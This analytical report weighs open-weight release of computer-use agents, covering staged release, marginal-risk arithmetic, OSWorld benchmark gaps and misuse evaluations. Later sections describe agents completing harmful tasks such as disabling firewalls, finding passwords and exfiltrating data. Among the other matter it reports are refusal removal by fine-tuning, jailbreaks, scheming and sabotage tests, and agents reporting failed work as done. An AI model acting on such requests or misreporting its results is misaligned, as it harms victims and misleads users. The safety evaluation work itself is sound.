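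Rivals can also catch up by distilling closed models. Amodei believes that distillation brings Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, and many of the companies that practise it publish their weights. Withholding a model entirely would prevent this, but it would also deprive everyone who could have used the model. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in November to let its safety and security measures catch up. Developers of open models can keep working during such a pause, which is one reason Amodei wants safety testing to be global and to include China.

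## The case for releasing in stages, after testing

Closed weights give defenders time, and some developers want to use that time to prepare for publication. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) argues for publishing in steps. The company, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, had published two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, that July. Like Amodei, it calls safe open-weight models public goods but opposes publishing everything. It adds the condition that the people who would have to defend against a model's misuse must be ready, which tests of the model can't establish.

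### Widening access

Thinking Machines first asks which harmful tasks a model can complete, how easily people can get hold of it, and what happens once someone removes its guardrails. It then looks at the model's surroundings, which it calls the ecosystem, and asks whether organisations can patch their systems early or catch an attack in progress. A model that is too risky to release in spring may be safe enough by autumn if defences improve.

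Access then widens in steps. A developer might first let a small group send requests to a hosted model, then open the service to everyone while monitoring use. Next it can offer hosted fine-tuning, which lets customers retrain the model on their own data while the weights stay on the developer's servers. It publishes the weights last, if at all. At each step the developer should choose "the most open option the evidence supports".

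Hosted fine-tuning gives customers many of the benefits of having the weights. It also lets a malicious customer train the model to do more harm than prompting alone would allow, though the provider can still watch for this and end the customer's access. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, so the staged approach suits its business.

Thinking Machines wants each group with early access to put it to use. Defenders can look for weaknesses, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview, and fine-tune the model to build their own tools. The company cites a team that won a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, after fine-tuning a model to find and fix software flaws. Vetted safety researchers would get access to the model's internals. The company concedes to supporters of open weights that having them to study let researchers learn how easily people can strip out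 a model's refusals.

The statement is mostly about hacking, but the same steps could work for desktop agents. During the hosted stage, for example, a bank could run a new agent against a copy of its website to test whether its fraud checks detect the agent.

### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

Before publishing the weights, Thinking Machines' own staff tested both models' knowledge and practical ability in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also tested the models with direct requests for harmful content, harmful tasks for an agent with tools, and harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages, paired with similar but harmless prompts. The results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

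Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users, including children. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell when it was being tested.

The last part was a fine-tuning study to find out the worst the models could do. OpenAI had set the precedent with its gpt-oss models. Wallace and colleagues' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) points out that developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe prompts, even though a determined attacker would retrain it first. The OpenAI team therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss to be harmful, to see how dangerous an attacker could make the models.

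Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) says the model was well below the frontier in the abilities relevant to loss of control. The card also says that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests that are indirect or framed as role-play, and it advises developers to add their own filters.

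The card and Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) report scores from two safety tests. FORTRESS measures how well a model resists harmful prompts and whether it still answers harmless ones. StrongREJECT also tests refusals. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Model | FORTRESS, harmful prompts | FORTRESS, harmless prompts | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling (open) | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
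| Inkling-Small (open) | 71.6% | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 (open) | 86.3% | 90.1% | 99.4% |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 71.3% | 90.0% | 98.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | 65.6% | 97.2% | 99.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 82.4% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 96.0% | 55.1% | 98.7% |

The models score almost the same on StrongREJECT. On FORTRESS, Inkling does well for an open-weight model, while Fable 5 resists the most harmful prompts but does badly on the harmless ones. These scores are for unaltered models, however, which is the weakness Wallace and colleagues identified. The fine-tuning study is much better evidence of what an attacker could do with the weights, but neither model card gives any figures from it or from the outside testers, so readers cannot check the most important part of the company's conclusion.

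### Marginal risk

The verdict on Inkling is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it.

Expected harm here means the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. If criminals can already download an equally good agent, the marginal risk of releasing another may be close to zero even though both are dangerous, so a low marginal risk doesn't show that a model is safe.

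Marginal risk also depends on how easily people can use a model's harmful abilities. Thinking Machines considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, its capacity for customisation or its accessibility would make this easier. Accessibility can differ greatly between models. The uncompressed Inkling needs eight of Nvidia's B300 processors, or sixteen of an older type, while the model in Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (November 2026) runs on a laptop. A fraudster who can't afford a server might find the smaller model more useful, even if larger open-weight models are more capable.

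The result also depends on what a developer counts as already available. Suppose, using invented figures, that agents anyone can download cause £100 million of fraud a year. Five developers then publish better agents in turn, and each release raises the expected annual loss by 9%. Each developer compares its agent with what was available the day before its release, and treats any increase below 10% as immaterial.

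| Release | Expected annual loss | Rise since the last release | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £109.0 million | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | £118.8 million | 9% | 19% |
| 3 | £129.5 million | 9% | 30% |
| 4 | £141.2 million | 9% | 41% |
| 5 | £153.9 million | 9% | 54% |

All five releases pass, and fraud rises by more than half. If the developers had instead agreed to keep total fraud within 25% of the original £100 million, the first two releases would have passed and the third would have failed.

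The third developer could fairly object that holding back its agent would prevent only £10.7 million of fraud a year, and less than £1 million in total if a rival published an equal agent a month later. That is the right calculation for one company deciding alone, but if every company reasons this way, none takes responsibility for the other £43 million. A regulator, or a group of developers acting together, has more reason to use the fixed baseline.

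Better defences also change the totals. If banks improved their checks and cut all these losses by a third, the total after five releases would be about £103 million, well within the fixed limit. This is roughly how a better-prepared ecosystem could justify a release. But without the five releases, the same checks would have cut the loss to £67 million, so the releases would still add £36 million a year.

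The baseline of available models is moving quickly. In July, Thinking Machines compared Inkling with models such as Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2. In November, its *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) compared the successor with a newer group. Inkling 2 Small was unexceptional in that group, scoring 25.4% on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, against 17.3% for Kimi K3 and 28.5% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. But it scored far higher than July's Inkling-Small, which got 5% on the same test, according to *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. On AutomationBench-AA, which tests agents, the score rose from 5% to 46%. These tests measure ability, not harm, but they show how much can change in just over three months while each new model still looks ordinary beside its rivals.

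Earlier releases can also help to produce later ones. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training its Inkling model. A full estimate of Kimi K2.5's marginal risk would have had to include some share of what Inkling made possible, but nobody could have known what that would be when Moonshot AI released the earlier model.

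### What the developers of desktop agents report

Inkling is a general-purpose model that accepts images and can call tools, so a developer could connect it to a computer-use harness. But its tests leave out much of what matters for computer use. Neither model card reports a test of hijacking or of work on a real desktop. Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage, which are very different from mistakes such as emailing the wrong person.

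H Company builds its models for computer use, and its announcements of *Holo3.1* report task scores, speeds and hardware, but no tests of misuse, hijacking or unsafe action. The company also writes that it repeatedly found that strong performance in one setting did not necessarily carry over to another device or harness. Trained caution may not carry over either, in which case a developer would have to test for it in several harnesses.

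Wang and colleagues gave the study of risks as a reason for making OpenCUA open, but the results they put first measure ability, such as finding the right item on a screen. Their offline test compares each step an agent takes with actions known to be correct, which shows whether the agent can do a task but not whether it would refuse one it shouldn't do.

The newest of these releases, OpenGCUA, came out in October. The prompt in its harness for real Macs instructs the model to ask before buying or deleting anything, but no code enforces this. Zhou and colleagues therefore advise people to run it only on a computer they could do without. The researchers could include safety tests when they publish their trained models.

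OpenAI's system card for Operator, by contrast, gave figures for all three kinds of harm in January 2025. OpenAI was reporting on its own product and could choose what to publish, but customers at least had figures to check. An office choosing Holo3.1 based on its announcements would have to run such tests itself.

The usual tests for dangerous knowledge would also miss many of the ways people could misuse a desktop agent. Thinking Machines hopes that developers can remove some dangerous abilities without harming general intelligence, for instance by filtering specialised material out of the training data. It admits that a capable model might work out the missing knowledge. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for projects such as training a model to defend systems without making it much better at attacking them.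 Neither idea looks promising against invoice fraud, because an agent sends a forged invoice with the same clicks as a real one.

For a more useful test, the developer could remove the agent's refusals, put it in a good harness, and give it fraudulent tasks on imitation websites. The developer could then compare the agent with the best one already available for download and with an ordinary script, and also with a fixed older model to estimate the total change.

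### Too slow, or too hard to undo

Supporters of open weights can object that releasing in stages keeps defenders waiting. During the July break-in, Hugging Face needed a model immediately, and a provider's filters might have blocked its work if the model had still been at the hosted stage. Thinking Machines accepts that the stages have to move fast enough for what defenders learn to stay relevant. Some benefits also come only when the weights are released. For example, another hosted service doesn't help a hospital that wants to keep its screenshots on its own network.

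So far the waits at Thinking Machines have been short. It published Inkling's weights on 15 July, the day it announced the model, and Inkling-Small's on 30 July, after a preview of about two weeks. Inkling 2 Small began as a hosted model on 5 November, with the weights due the following week. Customers could fine-tune it on Tinker immediately but had to wait for the public release to download the results. The company published Inkling 2 Mini's weights the day it announced the model. Defenders would have lost very little time, especially compared with the four months that Anthropic held back Mythos.

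People who prefer closed weights will see those short waits as the problem. A week or two is little time to patch software or learn how people misuse a model. Thinking Machines gave a target date for releasing Inkling 2 Small's weights while outside testing was still going on. It made the release conditional on finishing that testing, but a date only a week away leaves little time to deal with a bad result. Monitored access is also limited because someone planning a serious fraud has good reason to behave while the provider is watching and wait until they can download the weights.

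Publishing the weights, the final stage, is also still irreversible, as Thinking Machines acknowledges. A developer could withhold the weights indefinitely, but it would then be running a closed model with a fine-tuning service.

Much therefore depends on the rules for moving from one stage to the next. The July statement doesn't specify what evidence is enough, how to allow for uncertainty, which changes should halt a release or how to measure whether the ecosystem is ready. The company said it would publish a more detailed framework, including conditions for stopping. Without limits fixed in advance, the developer judges its own evidence, often with a release already planned. The public then has to trust that judgement, much as it did when Anthropic decided who could use Mythos Preview.

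## How close open agents come to commercial ones

The arguments for and against releasing weights both depend partly on how capable open agents already are. Most claims about their capability are based on one test, OSWorld-Verified.

### How OSWorld-Verified works

Each OSWorld task begins on a virtual machine that runs Ubuntu, a version of Linux. The agent receives a plain-language request, for example to turn on Chrome's "Do Not Track" feature or reopen the last closed tab. It works from screenshots, using a mouse and keyboard, until it ends the run or reaches a step limit, now usually 100. A program then checks the machine's state, such as a setting or a saved file. The score is the share of tasks completed. According to Steel.dev's *OSWorld* (2026), a page that tracks published results, people completed 72.36% of the tasks in the original study and the best model at the time completed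 12.24%.

XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page records that in July 2025 the test's developers fixed tasks that users had reported as faulty, cut the time for a full run to under an hour, and gave the test its current name. The test has 369 tasks, but many developers omit the eight that need Google Drive, leaving 361.

The tasks are realistic but mostly simple. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives the examples of adding page numbers to a document and exporting a spreadsheet as a CSV file. It also warns that the test has changed over time, so older and newer scores are hard to compare.

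OSWorld's grading program checks only the final result, so an agent that makes mistakes and recovers gets the same mark as one that makes none. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) scored agents on more than 2,800 intermediate goals across over 300 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 got 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

### The scores since 2025

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the results that the OSWorld team has verified. OpenAI's computer-use agent, which dated from January 2025, scored 31.3% that July. The open model OpenCUA-72B scored 45.0% in October, but by the end of that month Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 62.9%, almost 18 points higher.

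The gap between OpenCUA-72B and Sonnet 4.5 depended on how many steps the agents could take. With a limit of 15 steps, OpenCUA trailed by only 3.9 points. Raising the limit to 100 added 6 points to OpenCUA's score and 20 to Sonnet's.

By August 2026 the gap between open and commercial agents had narrowed considerably. H Company's Holo3-35B-A3B scored 80.4%, Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4% and Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0%. Some later results are higher, but they come from the developers' own runs. The most important is the 86.2% that *Qwen-CUA* (Lu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports for the computer-use model of the same name, which Alibaba's Qwen team built with XLANG Lab.

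| Model | OSWorld-Verified | Who vouches for the score | Public weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 87.6% | Its developers | Unconfirmed |
| Qwen-CUA | 86.2% | Its developers | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 86.1% | Its developer | Unconfirmed |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | OSWorld team | No |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | OSWorld team | No |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 82.0% | Its developer | Yes |
| Holo3-35B-A3B | 80.4% | OSWorld team | Yes |
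| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | OSWorld team | Yes |

Developers known for releasing open models may not release every model openly. Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models, but Steel.dev lists no repository for Qwen3.8-Max. The model card that AlphaNeural reproduces lists Qwen-CUA under the Apache 2.0 licence but does not cover the larger Qwen-CUA-Max. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro has a Hugging Face repository. H Company calls Holo3.1 its first release to include compressed weights, which implies that it had published Holo3's weights only at full size.

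On these figures, an open model has caught up with Fable 5, but there are two reasons for caution. XLANG Lab helped create both OSWorld and Qwen-CUA, and the 86.2% has not yet been confirmed on the OSWorld team's verified list. The table may also leave out the strongest closed models. For example, Steel.dev's October list has no score for GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI has published one on the harder OSWorld 2.0.

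### Which gaps survive the uncertainty

A score on 361 tasks is an estimate, much like the result of an opinion poll. If the tasks were a random sample of ordinary desktop work, a score of 80% would have a standard error of

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 361) ≈ 0.021,

or about two percentage points. The 95% range would run roughly four points either side.

The error in the gap between two models combines the errors in both scores. For Holo3 and Fable 5, the combined error is √(2.1² + 1.8²) ≈ 2.8 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation only for gaps above about 5.4 points. The 3-point gap between Holo3 and Opus 5 and the 4-point gap between MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Fable 5 are below that threshold, and Holo3's 5.6-point deficit against Fable 5 is just above it. The gaps well above it are the older ones, such as Sonnet 4.5's lead over OpenCUA-72B, and the 10-point gap between Kimi K2.6 and Opus 5.

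All the models take the same tasks, so if they tend to fail the same ones, the formula overstates the uncertainty about a gap. But the formula also ignores differences in how people run the test. Most verified scores come from a single run, and Holo3's two runs were three or four points apart. The harness can matter even more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a verified score of 72.1%, but it scored 78.5% when Anthropic ran it in a revised harness. A five-point gap between two developers' own figures is therefore weak evidence that either model is better.

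### New tasks, lower scores

A model with general skill at using computers should also do well on tasks that its developer has not seen. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,000 generated tasks in 33 desktop applications, using programs that inspect each application's internal state. A task has about seven checks on average, and a model must pass all of them to complete it.

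| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OpenComputer | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 75.0% | 68.3% | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (closed) | 72.5% | 64.4% | 8.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | 73.1% | 58.8% | 14.3 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B (open) | 56.2% | 32.3% | 23.9 |
| EvoCUA-8B (open) | 46.1% | 10.9% | 35.2 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B (open) | 41.8% | 7.8% | 34.0 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B (open) | 52.3% | 5.7% | 46.6 |

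Harder tasks lower every model's score, and they should hurt weaker models more because small errors add up over a long task. If moving to OpenComputer is roughly like lengthening each task by a factor of *k*, a success rate of *p* becomes *pᵏ*. GPT-5.4's drop implies that *k* is about 1.33. With the same *k*, GUI-Owl should have dropped to about 42% and Kimi K2.6 to about 66%. They scored 5.7% and 58.8%, so greater length would explain only a small part of GUI-Owl's drop.

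The small models may have learned habits that suit OSWorld's applications and tasks, but training on many artificial tasks doesn't always have this effect. In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues trained two models on 32,122 such tasks. The larger model scored 72.6% on OSWorld-Verified and 56.0% on WebArena, which tests work on websites. This gap of about 17 points is similar to Claude Opus 4.8's gap of about 18 on the same two tests.

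Size is probably part of the explanation too. The three models that fell furthest have only eight or nine billion parameters, and Gemini-3-Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line of closed models, scored only 16.4% on OpenComputer. Kimi K2.6 is much larger, so it is a fairer comparison with the leading closed models. It scored slightly higher than Sonnet 4.6 on OSWorld-Verified but 5.6 points lower on OpenComputer, a gap more than twice its standard error. OSWorld-Verified, the older test, seems to overstate how well open models perform, slightly for large models and much more for small ones.

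### Tasks that take people an hour or more

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, such as submitting an expense claim or completing a visa form from information spread across several places. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI. Agents usually have 500 steps per task. Each task has about 27 checkpoints. Agents get one score for the share of tasks they complete in full and a partial score based on the share of checkpoints they pass.

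OSWorld 2.0 separates models that previously looked equal. The first two rows below come from the verified OSWorld results and from the OSWorld 2.0 developers' own runs. The other rows come from Lu and colleagues, who limited the models to screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, partial | OSWorld 2.0, full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | 73.1% | 22.1% | 4.6% |
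| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (closed) | 72.1% | 41.5% | 8.3% |
| Qwen-CUA (open) | 86.2% | 48.4% | 18.5% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 78.7% | 47.5% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 83.4% | 54.8% | 20.3% |

Kimi K2.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were a point apart on the short tasks, but Sonnet's partial score on the long ones was almost twice Kimi's. Qwen-CUA did much better than Kimi but also fell behind on the long tasks, where it trailed Opus 4.8 by 6.4 points despite leading it by 2.8 on the short ones.

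The newest closed models are further ahead. Steel.dev lists partial scores of 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for its run, and OpenAI used only the tasks that need no internet connection. These scores therefore aren't strictly comparable with each other or with those in the table. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists Kimi K3 at 58.3% but doesn't indicate whether the model's weights are public.

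Among these models, Qwen-CUA has the highest score of those known to be downloadable, at 48.4%, about 18 points below Fable 5 and 22 below Opus 5. Differences in setup could explain some of these gaps, but sampling error is unlikely to explain all of either one. Even under the worst-case assumption about how scores vary between tasks, the standard error of the difference between two models on 108 tasks is under seven points.

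### How much a better harness adds

All these scores depend on both the model and its harness, and a better harness can raise a weak model's score more than a strong one's. When Zhou and colleagues tested eight models in OpenGCUA, the average gain was 19.6 points, but gains varied widely between models. The figures below are for five of the eight, on the 82 OSWorld 2.0 tasks that work offline. "Clicks" means the model could use only the mouse and keyboard.

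| Model | Partial, clicks | Partial, OpenGCUA | Full, clicks | Full, OpenGCUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.1% | 75.7% | 36.6% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.7% | 70.1% | 29.3% | 36.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 40.7% | 59.2% | 15.9% | 22.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 29.6% | 64.9% | 14.6% | 29.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 28.0% | 57.7% | 8.5% | 26.8% |

The last three models come from Chinese developers that published the weights of earlier versions. The gap between the best and worst of the eight models was 39 points with clicks alone and 18 points with the OpenGCUA harness. GLM-5.3-Flash with OpenGCUA scored higher than Opus 5 with clicks alone. But Anthropic's customers can also use a better harness, which puts Opus 5 five points ahead.

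Much of the improvement came from letting the models work without the screen. GLM-5.3-Flash rose from 29.6% to 55.8% once it could run text commands as well as click, which was about three-quarters of its total gain. Writing programs and the harness's other features added the rest. A model that is poor at operating windows may be good at programming, and many office tasks mainly involve reading and changing files.

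*StateAct*, published in July 2026, describes a harness in which the main agent works through code, a second agent handles steps that need the screen, and a final check looks for missing or unsaved results. Only 28 of the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 needed the second agent. On OSWorld-Verified, the harness raised a model with 31 billion parameters from 66.9% to 81.1%, while Claude Opus 4.8 rose only from 80.9% to 81.9%. On OSWorld 2.0, the smaller model rose from 7.6% to 43.2%, and Opus's partial score rose from 54.8% to 61.6%. The smaller model is internal to the project, so its results aren't for an agent anyone can download, but many open models are about that size.

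More tools can also make a model perform worse. When Lu and colleagues gave Qwen-CUA a command line for a set of tasks on a simulated user's computer, it needed fewer turns, but its score fell from 58.7% to 55.1%. They concluded that the model had not learned when to switch between commands and clicks. Some tasks also have no shortcut that a harness could provide. On a supplier's website, for instance, an agent may have to fill in the form as a person would, so the scores for clicking alone are a better guide there.

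### Speed and cost

Zhou and colleagues set four tasks on a real Mac: analysing a workbook, filling in a PDF form, finding food that met dietary restrictions and comparing hotels. GPT-6 Astra completed all four, and Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-Max each completed three. With so few tasks, a difference of one could easily be luck.

Qwen and Astra differed much more clearly in how much reasoning text they produced, with Qwen writing 19.4 times as much. On the workbook task, where both succeeded, Qwen used 92,974 reasoning tokens (pieces of text) and Astra used 1,487. In another run, Qwen took a screenshot of the page in front, found that it was the wrong shop and had to switch. But Qwen's tokens are so much cheaper that it still cost only about $1.49 a task, compared with $18.29 for Astra.

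A user waiting for the result may care more about time. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) covers 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The best closed models, including GPT-6 Astra, scored 98% using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. At the models' usual output speeds, GPT-6 Astra would take 1.5 minutes to generate its output for a task, while the open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro would take 60.4 minutes. Those figures leave out the time the applications take to respond. Even without that time, an hour per task would rule out MiMo for a lot of routine office work, however accurate it was.

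### What it takes to run one

Holo3.1 and Qwen-CUA are both open-weight, but they need very different machines. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of the smallest Holo3.1 model, with 0.8 billion parameters, take up about 1.6 GB of memory, and those of the 4-billion-parameter model take up about 8 GB. The largest model has 35 billion parameters and needs about 70 GB, or around 18 GB when compressed to four bits per parameter, which a good desktop computer can hold. The "A3B" in its name means that only about 3 billion parameters are active at a time, which makes it faster but doesn't reduce the memory it needs.

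Qwen-CUA has 397 billion parameters, and its weights take up roughly 807 GB. The model card suggests running it on eight Nvidia H200 processors with 141 GB of memory each, or 1,128 GB in total. That leaves about 320 GB for the agent's screenshot history and other working data. A company could rent such a server, but few individuals will have one.

The large models' benchmark results don't apply to the small ones. Holo3's 80.4% is the score of the 35-billion-parameter version. For the 4- and 9-billion-parameter Holo3.1 models, H Company reports 72% on AndroidWorld, a test of phone use, against 79.3% for the largest. The drop is modest, but OpenComputer showed that other models of about that size can do very badly on unfamiliar desktop tasks. Until someone tests the small Holo3.1 models on such tasks, a laptop owner has little reason to expect commercial quality from them.

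### What "near-commercial" can fairly mean

The largest open models, when run on a server, come close to commercial ones on short tasks in common desktop applications. By its developers' figures, Qwen-CUA's score is indistinguishable from Fable 5's.

On longer and more varied work, open agents are more accurately described as a few months behind commercial ones. Lu and colleagues compared the open model Qwen-CUA with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on seven tests of ability. It beat GPT-5.5 on five and Opus 4.8 on two, and most of its losses were small. LLM Reference's *OSWorld-Verified* page dates Opus 4.8's launch score to 28 May, and Qwen-CUA appeared in August, so it came close to a leading commercial model in under three months. By then, though, Anthropic had released two better models.

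An office choosing between agents would learn more by testing them on its own work, in the harness it plans to use. With fifty tasks, a score of 80% would have a standard error of nearly six points. That is too imprecise to rank Qwen-CUA against Fable 5, but precise enough to reveal a collapse like GUI-Owl's. Someone would have to check the finished files, because the agents' reports are unreliable. In tests by Artificial Analysis, the agent reported the work as done and mentioned no problem in 349 of 400 finished attempts that lost points.

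## How much free release adds to misuse

As open agents get better at ordinary desktop work, they also become more useful to dishonest people, since an agent that can file an expense claim can also file a false one. How much a free release helps those people depends on what they are trying to do.

Some misusers want to abuse interfaces, for example by opening fraudulent accounts, running scams through a dating site or filling in the same benefits form hundreds of times under different names. Others want to break into computer systems. Break-ins mostly rely on code and typed commands, so a model that is bad at clicking can still be good at them.

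Researchers have tested intrusion far more thoroughly than interface abuse. The two require different skills and defences, so a model's hacking score is poor evidence of how much it would help a fraudster who works through ordinary websites.

### Whether the models refuse

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, August 2025) introduced CUAHarm, a test of 104 harmful tasks. Half are malicious requests of the kind people put to chatbots. The other half require the agent to act on a computer, for example by switching off a firewall, finding stored passwords or changing the revenue figure in a company document. The researchers gave each agent an isolated machine, the machine's password and 15 steps, and asked for each task directly, without jailbreaks. A program then inspected the machine to see whether the agent had succeeded.

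Most of the models followed their instructions. Among the closed models, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 90% of the 52 computer tasks and refused 2%, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 54%, and GPT-5 completed 42%. The two open-weight models, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3 70B, completed 81% and 65%. The most and least compliant models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were both closed, so openness was a poor predictor of compliance.

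A low score on harmful tasks can reflect caution or lack of skill. To separate the two, Tian and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet versions of the tasks that were just as hard but had a harmless purpose. It stopped refusing, and its success rate rose from 59.6% to 82.7%. Its trained caution had therefore lowered its success rate on the harmful tasks by about 23 percentage points. If an open model were equally capable and cautious, an attacker could retrain it to remove that reduction.

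The same models did much less damage through the graphical interface. GPT-5 fell from 42% to 21% when it had to work from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard, and Llama fell from 65% to 17%. Agents asked to disable the firewall would open a browser or a word processor and get stuck. UI-TARS-1.5, a system built for graphical interfaces, reached 42%, against an average of 28% for the others, but on the firewall task it succeeded by opening a terminal and typing the command. These figures are more than a year old, and open agents have since become much better at working from the screen, so clumsiness probably offers less protection now than it did in 2025.

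The requests in CUAHarm are openly harmful. A careful criminal might instead give the agent a series of steps that each look innocent. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,653 cases of this kind. A typical case looks like a debugging or maintenance job, but the agent can finish it only by doing something harmful, such as copying out private data. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the record of each run and judged whether the agent had done the harm.

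Feng and colleagues mostly tested open models. Their results include Claude Code only as a harness for other developers' models. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent did the harm, for the six models they ran in each of two harnesses.

| Model | In Claude Code | In OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 82.9% | 70.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 78.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 65.6% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 57.8% | 64.1% |
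| Kimi K2 | 24.6% | 71.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.4% | 24.1% |

In Feng and colleagues' figures, three of the six models did more harm in Claude Code than in OpenClaw, which contradicts their claim that the rates were consistently higher in OpenClaw. The harness still made a large difference. Kimi K2 was harmful in a quarter of cases in one harness and nearly three-quarters in the other. The lowest scores may make some models look safer than they are, because an older model such as Qwen2.5-72B could have failed to finish the task.

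AgentHazard can't show whether closed models would do better. Some of its cases also hide the harmful instructions in files, which is closer to hijacking than to misuse. Neither test includes opening fake accounts or filling in forms in bulk.

The US government's testing centre, CAISI, found the same split between blunt requests and technical tasks in GLM-5.2, the open model that Hugging Face used in July. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking questions that had a clearly malicious purpose. Publicly known jailbreaks did not help much, and often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack, with up to 300 turns for each. This is less damning than it sounds, because security staff do this kind of work legitimately and the tasks contained no sign of criminal intent, though an attacker can also leave out any such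 sign.

These results are for GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals intact, so a person who had removed them would meet less resistance.

### What open models can do in a simulated attack

A model that complies with harmful requests is dangerous only if it can carry them out competently. In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability, days before Moonshot AI published the model's weights (CAISI, 2026).

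One of their tests was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that ends in data theft. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model starts with a foothold inside the network and can use up to 100 million tokens. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. The most capable American models, all closed, averaged 28.5.

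Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two best closed models managed six and seven. With so few runs, Kimi K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The average step reached is also easy to misread. TechInformed points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialised knowledge, so a model at step 17 has done much less than half the work.

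Kimi K3 did worse on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. It scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, which had done slightly worse in CAISI's earlier run. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The best closed models achieved the test's most serious outcome, running any code they chose on the target, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did not achieve it for any.

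Several features of the tests affect what they imply about real attacks:

- The simulated network has a deliberate route through it, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't mean success against a company that is paying attention.
- The evaluators again switched off the filters around the American models, so the public versions would be less useful to an attacker.
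- Kimi K3 took only a few of the tests because of how it was hosted at the time.
- AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models it tested, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. A determined attacker might try harder.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The open model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on short tasks, and Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, on simulated networks. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests and because a model may stall when it can't keep a long plan going, even if it has the hacking skill.

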